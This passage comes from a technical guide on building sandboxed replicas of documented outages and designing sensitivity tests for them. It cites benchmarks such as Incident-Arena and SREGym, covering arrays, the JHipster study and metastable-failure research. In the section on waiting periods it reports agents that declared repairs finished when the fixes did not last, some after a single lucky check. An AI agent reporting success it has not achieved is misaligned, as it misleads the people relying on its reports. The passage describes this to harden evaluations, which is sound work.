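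*Incident-Arena* includes a do-nothing run and a scripted run of the known solution for each of its 20 tasks. In the published experiment, the solution passed every task and doing nothing failed every one. The researchers repeat both runs in each experiment to catch tasks whose checks have drifted. They found no such requirement stated for any of the 12 other benchmarks they compared. *Incident-Arena*'s tasks begin with an already broken system, so doing nothing must leave it broken, but a replica begins before the outage, so doing nothing must leave the site running and the engineer's goal unmet.

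The second control removes the documented cause and then runs the harmful action. For Datadog, it turns on the setting that stops systemd-networkd from deleting other programs' rules, so the same update should be harmless. For Reddit, it points Calico at the newer "control-plane" label before the upgrade.

The two causes of the GitLab outage need separate controls. For the deletion on the wrong server, the safe action is already a control, since it clears the same directory on the other machine. For the missing backups, the control runs the backup job with pg_dump 9.6. With that change, deleting db1's data should still take the site down, but the standard restore should work.

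The control has to measure that restore as well as the amount of data lost, because working backups could look worse than none if judged by lost data alone. If the daily backup ran at 01:00, restoring it after the 23:30 deletion would lose more than 22 hours of changes, whereas GitLab lost about six hours because it had the afternoon's snapshot.

This control also catches a mistake that running only the harmful action would miss. If the builder creates the replica and deletes the data an hour later, the daily backup may not have run yet, which would leave the bucket empty whichever version of pg_dump is installed. The outage would then look right in every variant. But the bucket would also be empty with the correct pg_dump, so the tester could see that something other than the version is responsible.

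An incident version and its control must differ only in the cause. Wang and colleagues compared the files, tools and prompts of each incident version with those of its control. In 7 of their 108 rebuilt sandboxes no control passed, in some cases because the control lacked the path by which the harm happens. A Datadog control without Cilium would have the same flaw, because it would survive the update only by having no rules to delete. In related work on security, the pipeline in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) rebuilds reported software bugs in a vulnerable and a fixed version, and later replays each submitted attack on both.

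### Defects and symptoms

A builder in a hurry can produce an outage directly, for example with a script that deletes the routing rules in the Datadog replica or empties the bucket every night in the GitLab one. Both replicas would look convincing, but the sensitivity test would be worthless because every variant would reproduce the outage, whatever details it changed. The routing rules would vanish on Ubuntu 20.04 as well as on 22.04, and the bucket would be empty with any version of pg_dump.

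*SREGym*, a benchmark for agents that repair cloud systems, recommends injecting defects rather than symptoms. Many benchmarks use chaos-engineering tools, which disrupt a running system by killing pods, dropping network packets or slowing processors. The only real fix for such a disruption is to stop the tool. Six of the 36 repair scenarios in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, work this way. *SREGym* instead, for example, puts a wrong port in a configuration file or makes the operating system return disk errors, so the agent has something to find and repair.

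*SREGym* reports that a loop that keeps restarting pods can pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because the restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect. *SREGym* therefore tests the live system instead of the alerts, checking the success rate of user requests and the state of the processes and the cluster. For failures that can return, it keeps monitoring long enough to see whether they do.

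Restarting a replica can also help show whether it has the right fault. Restarting PostgreSQL can't bring back GitLab's files, so a GitLab replica that recovers after a restart has the wrong fault. Datadog's nodes worked again after a reboot, so a Datadog replica that stays broken after one is also suspect. Where the sources record what a restart did, the builder can add that result to the mechanism check.

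### Resetting and waiting

Every run needs a fresh copy of the variant, because the harmful action destroys data and even the safe action leaves a new database on db2. The copy needs fresh shared storage too, which is easier to forget. If the tester rebuilds the servers but keeps the bucket, a good backup from the cause-removed control could make the next variant's data recoverable. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar fault in KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors. The correct answers stayed in the processor's memory, where the program under test could read them.

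*Incident-Arena* creates a new cluster for each run and starts timing only after the deployment has finished and passed its readiness checks. A replica also needs a short health test at this point, such as loading a page and posting a comment. Without one, a variant that was never healthy can be mistaken for one that the harmful action broke.

Each run needs a waiting period at the end, especially for the safe action. *Incident-Arena* keeps fresh traffic running for 180 seconds after the agent stops and measures errors, delays and completed requests. It then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent hasn't damaged protected data or changed anything outside the task. In 782 failed runs, the repair was in place when the agent said it was finished but didn't last through a restart or the next trigger.

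The same researchers showed that a single check can mislead. They altered one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success after a test write went through in the brief gap before the fault came back. The longer check rejected all 11 reports.

A GitLab variant could mislead a tester in the same way. Just after the copy finishes, db2 is up to date under almost any settings, even ones that will soon make it fall behind, so the tester has to leave the traffic running. Three minutes may be too short if db2 falls behind slowly, so it is better to watch the lag until it has clearly levelled off or db2 has lost contact. The healthy limits should come from an undisturbed run of the same variant, since a busier variant will be slower even when nothing is wrong.

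### Repeating runs

Two runs of the same variant can still end differently. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that an identical fault can vary in severity, duration and reach, depending on the traffic, where Kubernetes has placed the pods and which requests are waiting for a retry. Scripting the actions removes the variation caused by a person's or an agent's decisions, but not the variation caused by these conditions.

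Suppose a tester has two replicas, makes five variants of each, and runs both actions five times per variant. The table shows how many of the five repeats reproduced the outage.

| Variant | Replica A | Replica B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

Both replicas reproduce in 80% of repeats, but they have different problems. If every variant had the same 80% chance, the counts would still differ by luck, with an expected variance of 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8 (the number of repeats times the chance of success times the chance of failure). The counts for replica A have a variance of 0.5, so chance explains them, and the invented details make no visible difference. The builder should look for something unstable that all the variants share, such as the moment at which the script interrupts the deletion.

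For replica B the variance is 5, more than six times the variance expected by chance. A variant with an 80% chance of reproducing the outage has a 1 in 3,125 chance of failing five times in a row. Something in variant 5 prevents the outage or makes the safe action fail. If the tester had run each variant only once, both replicas would most likely have shown four out of five variants reproducing.

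A few repeats are enough to identify a variant that never reproduces the outage, but detecting an occasional fault takes more. A variant that fails one time in five will get through three repeats without a failure 51% of the time, five repeats 33% of the time and ten repeats 11% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that even 15 sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%, and 30 sessions with about 11%. They reran 15 of their sandboxes 30 times each with one model. Every sandbox that had caused harm before did so again, every one that hadn't stayed harmless, and the controls caused no harm in 600 sessions. This consistency is reassuring, especially because an AI agent's choices add variation that a script doesn't have.

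Five repeats per variant is a reasonable start, with ten more wherever the results disagree. If they still disagree, the tester should report the variant as unstable and give the count, for example 11 of 15. Rerunning it until it passes, or letting a majority decide, would hide the instability. The tester should then look for the cause. If it is an accident of the sandbox, such as a script that starts before the database is ready, the builder can remove it and run all the variants again. If it was part of the original system, like Datadog's random update delay, the builder can hold it at a value that led to the outage and note this in the ledger.

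It helps to use the same five traffic recordings for every variant, so that the third repeat, for example, has the same load in each. The tester should also mix the order of the runs. If all the XFS variants run on an afternoon when the host machine is busy, the slowdown will look like an effect of XFS.

Running two actions and two controls five times each in twenty variants takes 400 runs, or 200 hours of machine time at half an hour per run. Running each control once per variant, and repeating it only where a result is surprising, reduces this to 240 runs and 120 hours, plus any repeats.

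## Choosing which combinations of details to run

A ledger with eight invented details and three possible values for each allows 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. At 12 runs, or six hours, per variant, testing every combination would take one machine about four and a half years. Changing one detail at a time takes only 17 variants (the baseline, plus two alternatives for each of the eight details) and 102 hours.

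Many researchers search too narrow a range of combinations. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers on how the results of mathematical models depend on their inputs. In 42% of them, the analysis did not properly explore the possible combinations of inputs.

### What changing one detail at a time misses

Suppose a builder can't fit GitLab's 300 GB database in the sandbox and has to invent a smaller size. As an extra precaution, the safe action in this replica copies the old contents of db2's data directory to a spare disk before clearing the directory. The builder also invents the size of that disk and the naming style of the application servers. The harmful action always causes the outage. The safe action fails only when the disk is small and the database is large, because the copy doesn't fit.

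| Spare disk | Database | Hostname style | Changes from the baseline | Reproduces? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ample | Small | app-01 | None | Yes |
| Small | Small | app-01 | One | Yes |
| Ample | Large | app-01 | One | Yes |
| Ample | Small | worker01 | One | Yes |
| Small | Large | app-01 | Two | No |
| Small | Small | worker01 | Two | Yes |
| Ample | Large | worker01 | Two | Yes |
| Small | Large | worker01 | Three | No |

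The baseline and the three single changes all reproduce the outage, so a tester who stopped there would report a reproduction rate of 100%. The true rate is 75%, or six of the eight combinations. Running all eight would also let the tester work out how much of the variation in the results each detail accounts for.

Changing one detail at a time missed the problem because the safe action succeeds if either the disk is ample or the database is small. The baseline had both, so removing one left the other. Single changes do find a problem when the outcome needs every one of several conditions. GitLab's backups, for example, failed because the backup server had no data directory and the tools defaulted to an older version. Changing either detail would have produced a working backup.

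Baselines tend to have this kind of spare capacity because the builder adjusted the first version until it worked, and adding disk space or removing data is an easy way to make it work. If this baseline's disk had been small, changing the size of the database would have revealed the problem immediately.

Changing one detail at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of details grows. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) give a geometric proof in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, which Saltelli and colleagues restate. If each detail is a quantity that can range from 0 to 1, the possible combinations of three details fill a cube. A tester who starts at the centre and changes one detail at a time moves straight towards a face, and so stays inside the ball that just touches the faces. That ball fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, but only about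 0.25% in ten, and the tester visits only a few lines inside it.

The 0.25% is the share of the 6,561 combinations that the tester runs, not the chance of finding a problem. Any 17 variants would cover the same share, but the one-at-a-time variants are also unusually similar to each other. None differs from the baseline in more than one detail, whereas a combination picked at random from the eight-detail ledger typically differs in five or six.

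Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time testing only for a model known to be linear, in which each input adds its own effect regardless of the others. A replica whose disk either fills up or doesn't is not linear. One way to improve the test is to repeat the single changes from several starting points. Three starting points would take 51 variants for the eight-detail ledger. In the example above, any starting point with a small disk or a large database would expose the failure.

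### Running every combination of a few details

A full factorial design includes every combination of the chosen values. The table above is a full factorial design for three details with two values each. This design can reveal any interaction among those details, but each added detail multiplies the number of variants. Four details with three values each need 81 variants, and five need 243.

This design suits a small group of details that the tester already suspects of interacting. In a GitLab replica, these might be how much traffic there is, how much old log db1 keeps, and how long db2 takes to copy the database. Testing every combination of three values for each takes 27 variants. The tester can leave the other details at their baseline values, but won't learn how those details interact with the group.

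Before choosing a design, the tester should group values that are expected to have the same effect. Software testers call such a group an equivalence class and run one value from each. In the GitLab ledger, for example, every limit on semaphore sets in the plausible range has the same effect on PostgreSQL, so one value is enough unless something else in the replica uses semaphores. Quantities such as traffic are harder to divide, because the tester may first have to search for the level at which the behaviour changes.

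### Covering every pair of values

A covering array is a list of variants in which every pair of values from different details appears at least once. For the three-detail example, four variants are enough:

- ample disk, small database, app-01
- ample disk, large database, worker01
- small disk, small database, worker01
- small disk, large database, app-01

That is the same number as the baseline and three single changes, but the last variant exposes the failure.

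The eight details in the ledger form 28 pairs, and each pair of details has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so the array must cover 252 pairs of values. A program can build the array by repeatedly choosing a variant that contains as many uncovered pairs as possible, until none are left. Each variant contains 28 pairs of values, so the array needs at least 252 / 28 = 9 variants. The 17 one-at-a-time variants cover only 140 pairs, because they leave out all 112 in which both values differ from the baseline.

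Real lists are longer than the minimum because some pairs inevitably repeat. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that they can be up to two or three times as long. They cite a program that covered all pairs of 20 inputs with ten values each in 180 tests, where the minimum was 100. At the same ratio, the eight-detail ledger would need about 16 variants.

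The same method works for larger groups of details. Covering every triple of values in the ledger takes at least 3³ = 27 variants, so a real list might have between 54 and 81. Covering every group of four takes at least 81, and perhaps as many as 243. ACTS, a tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produces lists for groups of two to six.

Adding a detail to a covering array requires few extra runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of details. A tester who isn't sure whether the hostname style matters can therefore leave it in. The number of runs grows much faster with the number of values per detail. Going from three values to five raises the minimum needed to cover every pair of values from 9 runs to 25.

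The program needs the ledger's rules about impossible combinations before it makes the list. If the tester instead deletes an impossible variant afterwards, as many as 28 pairs may go untested. Pairs can also go untested when a variant fails to build, so the tester should check which pairs appeared only in that variant and add another variant that contains them.

A single value that always prevents the outage can hide interactions among the other details. For example, if a Datadog ledger listed both Ubuntu versions, the variants on 20.04 couldn't show whether the order in which programs start matters, because the outage would never occur on that version. The tester should count those variants as failures to reproduce, then make a second array with Ubuntu fixed at 22.04 to look for other problems.

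### How many details a failure usually involves

Covering every pair of details is enough only if problems seldom need three or more details to coincide. The best evidence comes from ordinary software bugs. Slides published by NASA (2012) include a typical two-way example, a device that failed when someone set its altitude adjustment to 0 metres and its flow rate below 2.2 litres per minute, though neither setting caused a failure alone.

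Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data, and compared the results with earlier studies. No failure in any of the studies, including their own, needed more than six conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. Testing every pair of settings could have detected the faults behind 97% of 109 software-related recalls of medical devices, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that later studies, covering thousands of failures, also found none or almost none that involved more than six variables.

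The recall evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 109 recalls came from a set of 342 and the other records had too little information to tell how many conditions were involved. Those excluded records may well include the complicated cases. Pairs also did less well on the planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where they exposed more than 80% of two kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and the interface.

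Nobody has made the same count for outage replicas, and the comparison with bug reports is not exact. A bug report records what makes a program fail, whereas someone testing a replica wants to know what prevents a documented failure or spoils the safe action. Still, both depend on how many conditions have to coincide, and the examples so far (disk and database size; traffic and retained log) each involve two.

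Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, as it did in Datadog's outage. If the sources don't establish the order, the tester can enter it in the ledger as a separate detail, with values such as "update before Cilium" and "update after Cilium".

### Random samples

The simplest alternative is to draw the value of each detail at random, discard any variant that breaks a rule, and repeat until the budget runs out. If a problem affects a share p of all combinations, the chance that n random variants all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose each detail has three possible values. An interaction that needs one particular value for each of two details affects 1/9 of the combinations. An interaction among three details affects 1/27, and one among four affects 1/81.

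| Details involved | Chance of missing it with 20 variants | With 60 | With 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 9% | 0.1% | Close to 0 |
| Three | 47% | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| Four | 78% | 47% | 2% |

Random sampling is less efficient than a covering array when the tester can run only a few variants, because an array of about 16 would find every two-way problem for certain, provided nothing else in the variant hides it. But with random sampling, the tester can stop or continue at any point without spoiling the design, and the share of variants that reproduce the outage is a fair estimate of the rate across the whole ledger. The share from a covering array may not be, because the program chose its variants to include as many pairs as possible.

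### Deliberate extremes

Testers often try one variant with everything large and another with everything small. In the three-detail example, both reproduce the outage, because the large database fits on the large disk and the small database fits on the small disk. Extremes work better when the tester chooses them to strain one of the actions, in this case by pairing the large database with the small disk.

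For a GitLab replica, one such variant would make the safe action more likely to fail by combining heavy traffic, little retained log and a slow copy. Another would make the harmful action do less damage by combining the slowest filesystem with the largest database. These variants depend on the tester's understanding of the system, so they can't reveal an interaction that nobody thought of. They take little enough extra work to add to any other design, but they should be left out of the reproduction rate because the tester picked them hoping they would fail.

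### A test of the methods on 26,256 configurations

Comparing these methods fairly requires a system in which someone has already tested every combination. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, did this for JHipster, an open-source program that generates web applications. Its users choose among options such as the type of database and the way people log in. The researchers left out a few options, such as Oracle's proprietary database, and built and tested all 26,256 remaining configurations. The testing took four nights on 80 machines, a total of 4,376 hours, after eight person-months of work on the test software.

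More than a third of the configurations (9,376) failed. Six faults explained nearly all of these failures. Five occurred only when two particular options were combined, and the sixth required a combination of four. For example, the MariaDB database and the build tool Gradle could each work without the other, but an application that combined them didn't build because a template left out a component that the pairing needed.

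Because Halin and colleagues knew all six faults, they could measure how many each method would have found. They averaged the figures for random samples, the two extremes, and turning single options on or off over many attempts.

| Method | Configurations tested | Faults found, out of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JHipster team's own selection | 12 | 0 |
| Most options on, and most options off | 2 | 0.7 |
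| One option on, the rest off | 34 | 3.1 |
| One option off, the rest on | 34 | 2.4 |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 |
| Every triple | 126 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 |
| Every group of four | 374 | 6 |
| Random | 374 | 5.6 |

The team's 12 configurations, which the developers had considered representative, revealed none of the six faults. Turning single options on or off did worse than a random sample of similar size. The two extremes did well for so few tests, but adding more of the same kind hardly helped. All 574 configurations that qualified as extreme revealed only two of the faults.

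Random sampling did nearly as well as the covering arrays, but it is more likely to miss rare faults. One fault, a clash between the MongoDB database and logging in through a social network, affected only 128 configurations (about 0.5%). By the formula above, a random sample of 126 configurations would miss it 54% of the time. The array of 41 was certain to include it because it involved only two options. The array for triples included the fault that needed four options partly by luck, since covering all triples also covers many groups of four, but not necessarily all of them.

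The results also show why a covering array is a poor guide to the overall failure rate. The true rate was 36%, which the random samples matched on average. The rate was 43% in the array for groups of four and 27% among all the configurations with a single option off.

JHipster is only one system, and its faults were mostly mistakes in templates, which may combine differently from the invented details of a replica. The study is still a strong argument against relying on single changes or on a few configurations that seem typical. It also shows how easily test equipment can distort a large experiment. In one round, 2,325 configurations failed with the same network error, and the researchers had to run them again. Another 242 failures remained, which they attributed to their tools and environment.

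### An investigation with unknown inputs

When a single run takes weeks, none of these designs can be run in full. NIST faced this problem when it investigated the collapse of the World Trade Center towers in New York after terrorists flew airliners into them on 11 September 2001. Filliben, in *Statistical Approaches in the NIST World Trade Center Analysis*, explains that little physical evidence survived from the cores of the buildings, so the investigators relied on simulations of the impact, the spread of the fires, the heating of the steel and the response of the structure.

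According to NIST's *Final Report on the Collapse of the World Trade Center Towers* (2005), simulating one impact on a whole tower took about two weeks on a cluster of 12 computers. The final structural simulations took 22 days for the north tower and 14 for the south. The investigators therefore looked for the inputs that mattered most by simulating smaller parts first, such as an engine hitting a section of wall. These tests pointed to the speed, weight and angle of the aircraft, the strain at which materials broke, and the weight and strength of the building's contents. They also ruled out some inputs, such as the strength of the welds in the outer columns, which made no noticeable difference when changed.

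NIST then chose a low, a middle and a high value for each influential input and combined them into a less severe, a middle and a more severe case for each tower. For the north tower, the aircraft's speed was 443 miles per hour in the middle case and 472 in the more severe one. The choice of values had a large effect on the damage. NIST's *Federal Building and Fire Safety Investigation of the World Trade Center Disaster* (2005), a set of slides, reports that one core column of the north tower failed in the less severe case, three in the middle one and six in the more severe one.

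The investigators checked each stage against what people had seen or photographed, comparing the simulated holes in the walls with photographs and the stairwell damage with survivors' accounts. The less severe cases matched the evidence poorly, and NIST dropped them after the impact stage. The middle cases matched the holes slightly better than the more severe ones did. But photographs showed the south wall of the north tower bowing inwards before the collapse, and a later check found that it didn't bow in the middle case. NIST therefore used the more severe cases for the final simulations, in which the north tower became unstable after 100 minutes and the south after 43. The real towers had stood for 102 and 56 minutes. Changing the inputs affected the timing but not the order of events leading to the collapse.

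A builder can use tests of small parts to decide which details to combine. To check whether the filesystem matters in a GitLab replica, the builder can time the deletion of a large directory on ext4 and on XFS, which takes only minutes and doesn't require building the replica. If the difference is large, the filesystem belongs in a full factorial design. If it is small, the filesystem can stay in the covering array, where it adds little work, in case it matters in combination with another detail.

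The comparison with observed events needs more caution, because NIST wanted to find the conditions that had brought the towers down. It could therefore discard cases that didn't fit and adjust inputs within physical limits when a simulation departed from the evidence. The final agreement with that same evidence is less impressive than a successful prediction would be. A tester who wants to know how often a replica reproduces the outage can't discard a variant merely because it failed to do so.

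### Choosing by budget

The following suggestions assume a ledger of eight details with three values each, and six hours of machine time per variant.

With about 20 variants (120 hours), the best choice is a covering array for pairs, which should take about 16. The baseline can be one of them. The tester can use the other four for extremes, two that strain the safe action and two that make the harmful action as mild as possible. Changing one detail at a time would use 17 variants and leave 112 pairs of values untested.

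With about 60 variants (360 hours), it is better to keep the 20 variants above and add 40 random ones than to cover every triple, because an array that covers every triple might use the whole budget or exceed it. The random variants have a 78% chance of including any particular triple, and they provide an estimate of the reproduction rate, which the array can't.

Several hundred variants are enough for both an array and random variants. With 300, an array for triples would use at most about 80, leaving room for a few extremes and more than 200 random variants. The random variants would have a more than 90% chance of including any particular group of four values. If five details seem to work together, based on the ledger or the earlier results, a full factorial design for those five is a reasonable alternative and takes 243 variants. On ten machines, 300 variants take about a week and a half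 at most, even with some repeats and failed builds.

A tester who needs more combinations than time allows can run each action once per variant, without repeats or controls. Each variant then takes one hour instead of six, so 120 hours is enough for 120 variants. This is safe only if the baseline has given the same result many times in a row. The tester should then repeat every variant that fails to reproduce, along with a random selection of those that do, because a variant that reproduces once may still fail occasionally.

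## Data volume, load and fleet size

Most of the details so far have only a few possible values, such as ext4 or XFS. Quantities are harder to test because they can take any value in a wide range, and many outages begin only when a quantity passes a threshold. A sandbox is also far smaller than the system it copies, so the builder often has to change quantities that the postmortem states. If the fleet, traffic and database all shrink but the threshold stays the same, the outage no longer occurs.

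### Fleet size and the Kinesis outage

Amazon Kinesis processes streams of data as they arrive. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains that requests first reach a front-end fleet of many thousands of servers, which send each request to the right back-end cluster. Every front-end server keeps a map of where the data is, built partly from messages from the other front-end servers, and runs one operating-system thread for each of those servers.

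At 2:44 a.m. Pacific time on 25 November 2020, AWS began adding a relatively small number of servers to this fleet. As the existing servers detected the new ones, which can take up to an hour, they started more threads. Every server in the fleet then exceeded its operating system's thread limit. The servers could no longer finish building their maps, so they couldn't route requests. Kinesis was not fully back to normal until 10:23 that night.

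A replica with five servers and an ordinary thread limit would accept a sixth server without trouble. To see what the replica has to preserve, let N be the number of servers before the addition, k the number added, b the threads each server needs for its other work, and L the limit. The outage requires

N − 1 + b ≤ L < N + k − 1 + b

The left side is the number of threads per server before the addition, and the right side is the number after it. AWS doesn't give exact figures for any of these quantities, so all the numbers in this table are illustrative.

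| | Production | Replica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers before | 8,000 | 5 |
| Servers added | 100 | 1 |
| Threads per server for other work | 200 | 20 |
| Threads per server before | 8,199 | 24 |
| Threads per server after | 8,299 | 25 |
| Limits that produce the outage | 8,199 to 8,298 | 24 |

The builder therefore lowers the replica's limit to 24. To scale down the outage, the builder should write down the inequality behind it and choose small numbers that satisfy that inequality. Dividing every number by 1,600, the ratio of the two fleet sizes, would be a mistake because it would reduce a production limit of 8,250 to 5, and the servers need 20 threads before they contact each other.

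Linux can limit the threads of one user, one container or the whole machine, and AWS doesn't say which kind of limit its servers reached. If the five replica servers shared a computer and a single limit of 24 threads, they would fail to start, because they need 120 between them. Giving each container its own limit avoids this.

A small sandbox can also fail in ways the original didn't. AWS's engineers at first wrongly suspected a memory shortage, but a laptop might really run out of memory when the sixth server starts. The mechanism check should confirm that a server failed to create a thread because of the limit, and that memory was still free.

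The safe action has to add capacity without adding threads. AWS's short-term remedy was to use fewer, larger servers. In the replica, replacing the five servers with four larger ones reduces each server's thread count to 23, provided the script removes an old server before adding each new one.

The replica needs a separate inequality for recovery. AWS could bring back only a few hundred servers an hour, because a server that is building its map has little capacity left for requests. A replica of five servers with small maps will restart in minutes. If it is meant to reproduce the slow recovery, building the map must use most of each server's capacity there too.

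### Input length and the Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare's network passes web traffic to its customers' sites and filters out attacks. On 2 July 2019 the company released a new filtering rule to its whole network within seconds. Use of the processors that handled web traffic rose to nearly 100%, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers saw error pages for 27 minutes. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, traces the overload to a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. The part that caused the heavy processor use amounts to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything".

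Cloudflare's filter used PCRE, a regular-expression engine that backtracks. It tries one way of dividing the text between the first "anything" and the second, and if no equals sign follows, it goes back and tries another. Longer texts can be divided in more ways. For the text "x=" followed by n more x's, Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps when n is 1, 33 when it is 2, 45 when it is 3 and 555 when it is 20. All four counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15.

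If the formula holds for longer texts, 1,000 characters take about a million steps, 94 times as many as 100 characters. A method that Ken Thompson published in 1968 follows all the possibilities together and reads each character only once, so 1,000 characters take about ten times as much work as 100.

If the postmortem hadn't named PCRE, a builder could reasonably have chosen RE2 or Rust's regex engine, the two that Cloudflare considered as replacements because they guarantee run times. With either one, the rule might not overload the replica at any realistic request length.

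Even with PCRE, the replica fails only if the requests per second, multiplied by the processor time each one takes, exceed the processor time available. Suppose one processor core performs 100 million steps a second. It could check about 9,300 requests a second at 100 characters each, but only about 99 at 1,000 characters. A replica with one core can therefore run out of processor time under modest traffic if the requests are long enough.

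Cloudflare's own tests stayed below the threshold. Before the release, the company ran its filter, with the new rule, against a large collection of test requests. The tests passed and, according to the logs, took no longer than before. A builder who sent similar requests to the replica might also see no outage.

The content of the requests matters as well as their length. Twenty x's with no equals sign take 4,067 steps, seven times as many as the longest example above. The ledger should have one row for content and another for length. The builder must also leave out the safeguard against excessive processor use that Cloudflare had removed by mistake a few weeks before the outage.

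### Load, and failures that outlast their trigger

An overloaded system usually recovers when the extra load goes away. In a metastable failure it stays overloaded, because its own reaction to the overload creates more work. Retries are the most common cause. Slow answers make clients repeat their requests, and the repeats keep the answers slow. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations, most of them from public incident reports. They attribute at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade to this kind of failure, so anyone who builds replicas from postmortems is likely to come across one.

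Huang and colleagues describe three states. In the stable state, the system recovers from any temporary trigger. In the vulnerable state it works normally, but a large enough trigger can tip it into the failed state, where it remains after the trigger has ended. The system is certain to be stable if

normal load < capacity / w

where w is the largest factor by which the system's reaction can increase the work or reduce the capacity. If clients retry at most twice, each request can cost three attempts, so the system is stable below a third of its capacity. If they retry without limit, no load is certain to be safe. Above the stable limit, the outcome also depends on how long the trigger lasts. At half of capacity, for example, the reaction has to double the work before the trigger ends.

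A low load can hide a fault. Just before a long holiday weekend in July 2021, Microsoft engineers released code that used too much processor time. Traffic was light, so nothing went wrong until people came back to work. A replica with weekend traffic would not reproduce the outage.

Huang and colleagues also reproduced three metastable failures on a small scale. In one experiment, clients wrote to a MongoDB database on three modest servers, waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly cut the processor time available to the main server.

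| Requests per second | Cut in processor time | Length of cut | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovers |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Stays failed |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovers |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovers |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600. The researchers watched each run for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. A replica with settings this close to the boundary could give a different result if another program on the host machine were busy.

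Another experiment reproduced a failure at Twitter that involved garbage collection, the process by which a Java program frees memory it no longer needs. When requests queue up, more memory is in use, so garbage collection takes longer and the queue grows. The researchers stalled a small Java program for varying lengths of time at different request rates. At high rates even a short stall caused a lasting failure, but at low rates the program usually recovered unless the stall was very long. Raising the memory limit from 256 to 384 MB let it recover from longer stalls and at higher rates, so some combinations of rate and stall cause a lasting failure with 256 MB but only a temporary one with 384 MB. A builder might choose either limit just to fit the replica on a laptop.

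The third experiment used a 1 GB cache in front of a 15 GB database. At low request rates the system recovered even after losing the whole cache, but at higher rates a partial loss left it failing for the full hour of observation. Raising the timeout from one second to two let it survive larger losses. The share of requests that the cache normally answered also affected how large a loss the system could survive, so a builder who shrinks the database should check that this share hasn't changed.

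For any of these failures, the harmful action must end the trigger and keep the traffic running. If the replica recovers as soon as the trigger ends, the failure was an ordinary overload and the mechanism check should fail.

### Which values allow a retry storm

*SREGym*, the benchmark for repair agents, includes a retry storm in a hotel-booking application. The application receives 3,000 requests a second, and a brief burst of processor stress starts the failure. Clients wait only 50 milliseconds for a connection and retry up to 30 times. Each request can therefore be attempted 31 times, so the formula above guarantees stability only when load is below about 3% of capacity, compared with 20% in the MongoDB experiment, which allowed four retries.

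Such extreme values suit a benchmark, which needs the failure to occur reliably, but in an outage replica they would be a strong assumption. If a postmortem said only that clients retried aggressively, five retries after one second would be just as plausible, and the replica might then recover. A builder can also copy the retry settings faithfully but give the replica so much processor time that the retries do no harm. Similarly, the agents tested on *SREGym*'s metastable problems reliably found the fault in the application, but none identified both of the interacting components.

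In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) ask which values make such a failure possible. They use a mathematical model that tracks how many requests are waiting and how many are due for a retry, adjusted to match short simulations. In their main example, a server handles an average of 10 requests a second and clients retry three times. The researchers vary one quantity at a time.

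| Quantity | Value in the example | Values that allow a metastable failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests arriving per second | 9.5 | 9 to 10.5 |
| Requests handled per second | 10 | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| Timeout | 9 seconds | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Maximum queue length | 100 | Above 90 |

Three of the quantities are dangerous only within a range. For example, if fewer than 9 requests arrive each second, the queue empties after a surge, and if more than 10.5 arrive, the server is always overloaded, even without a trigger. Only the queue length has a single threshold, which follows from the 9-second timeout. At 10 requests a second, the last of 90 queued requests waits that long. If a builder limits the replica's queue to 50 to save memory, requests will wait only about 5 seconds and will seldom time out.

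A replica that handled one request a second with a queue of 10 would keep the same ratios but might not fail for as long. A run of quick requests can empty a short queue by chance, and in the model, recovery time rises steeply as the queue gets longer.

In some designs, the failure has no load threshold. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduced a retry storm in a simulation with only two components, a server that handles 35 requests per time step and a client that sends 30 per step and retries every four steps. One surge in demand caused a brief disruption, and another caused a permanent failure. The researchers argue that overload is only a symptom, and that the cause is how the components react to each other combined with the order in which the server does its work. The failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed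 attempt, or if the server handles new requests before retries. A builder whose client library already lengthens the wait after each failed attempt could raise the load indefinitely and never reproduce the original failure.

### How few machines are enough

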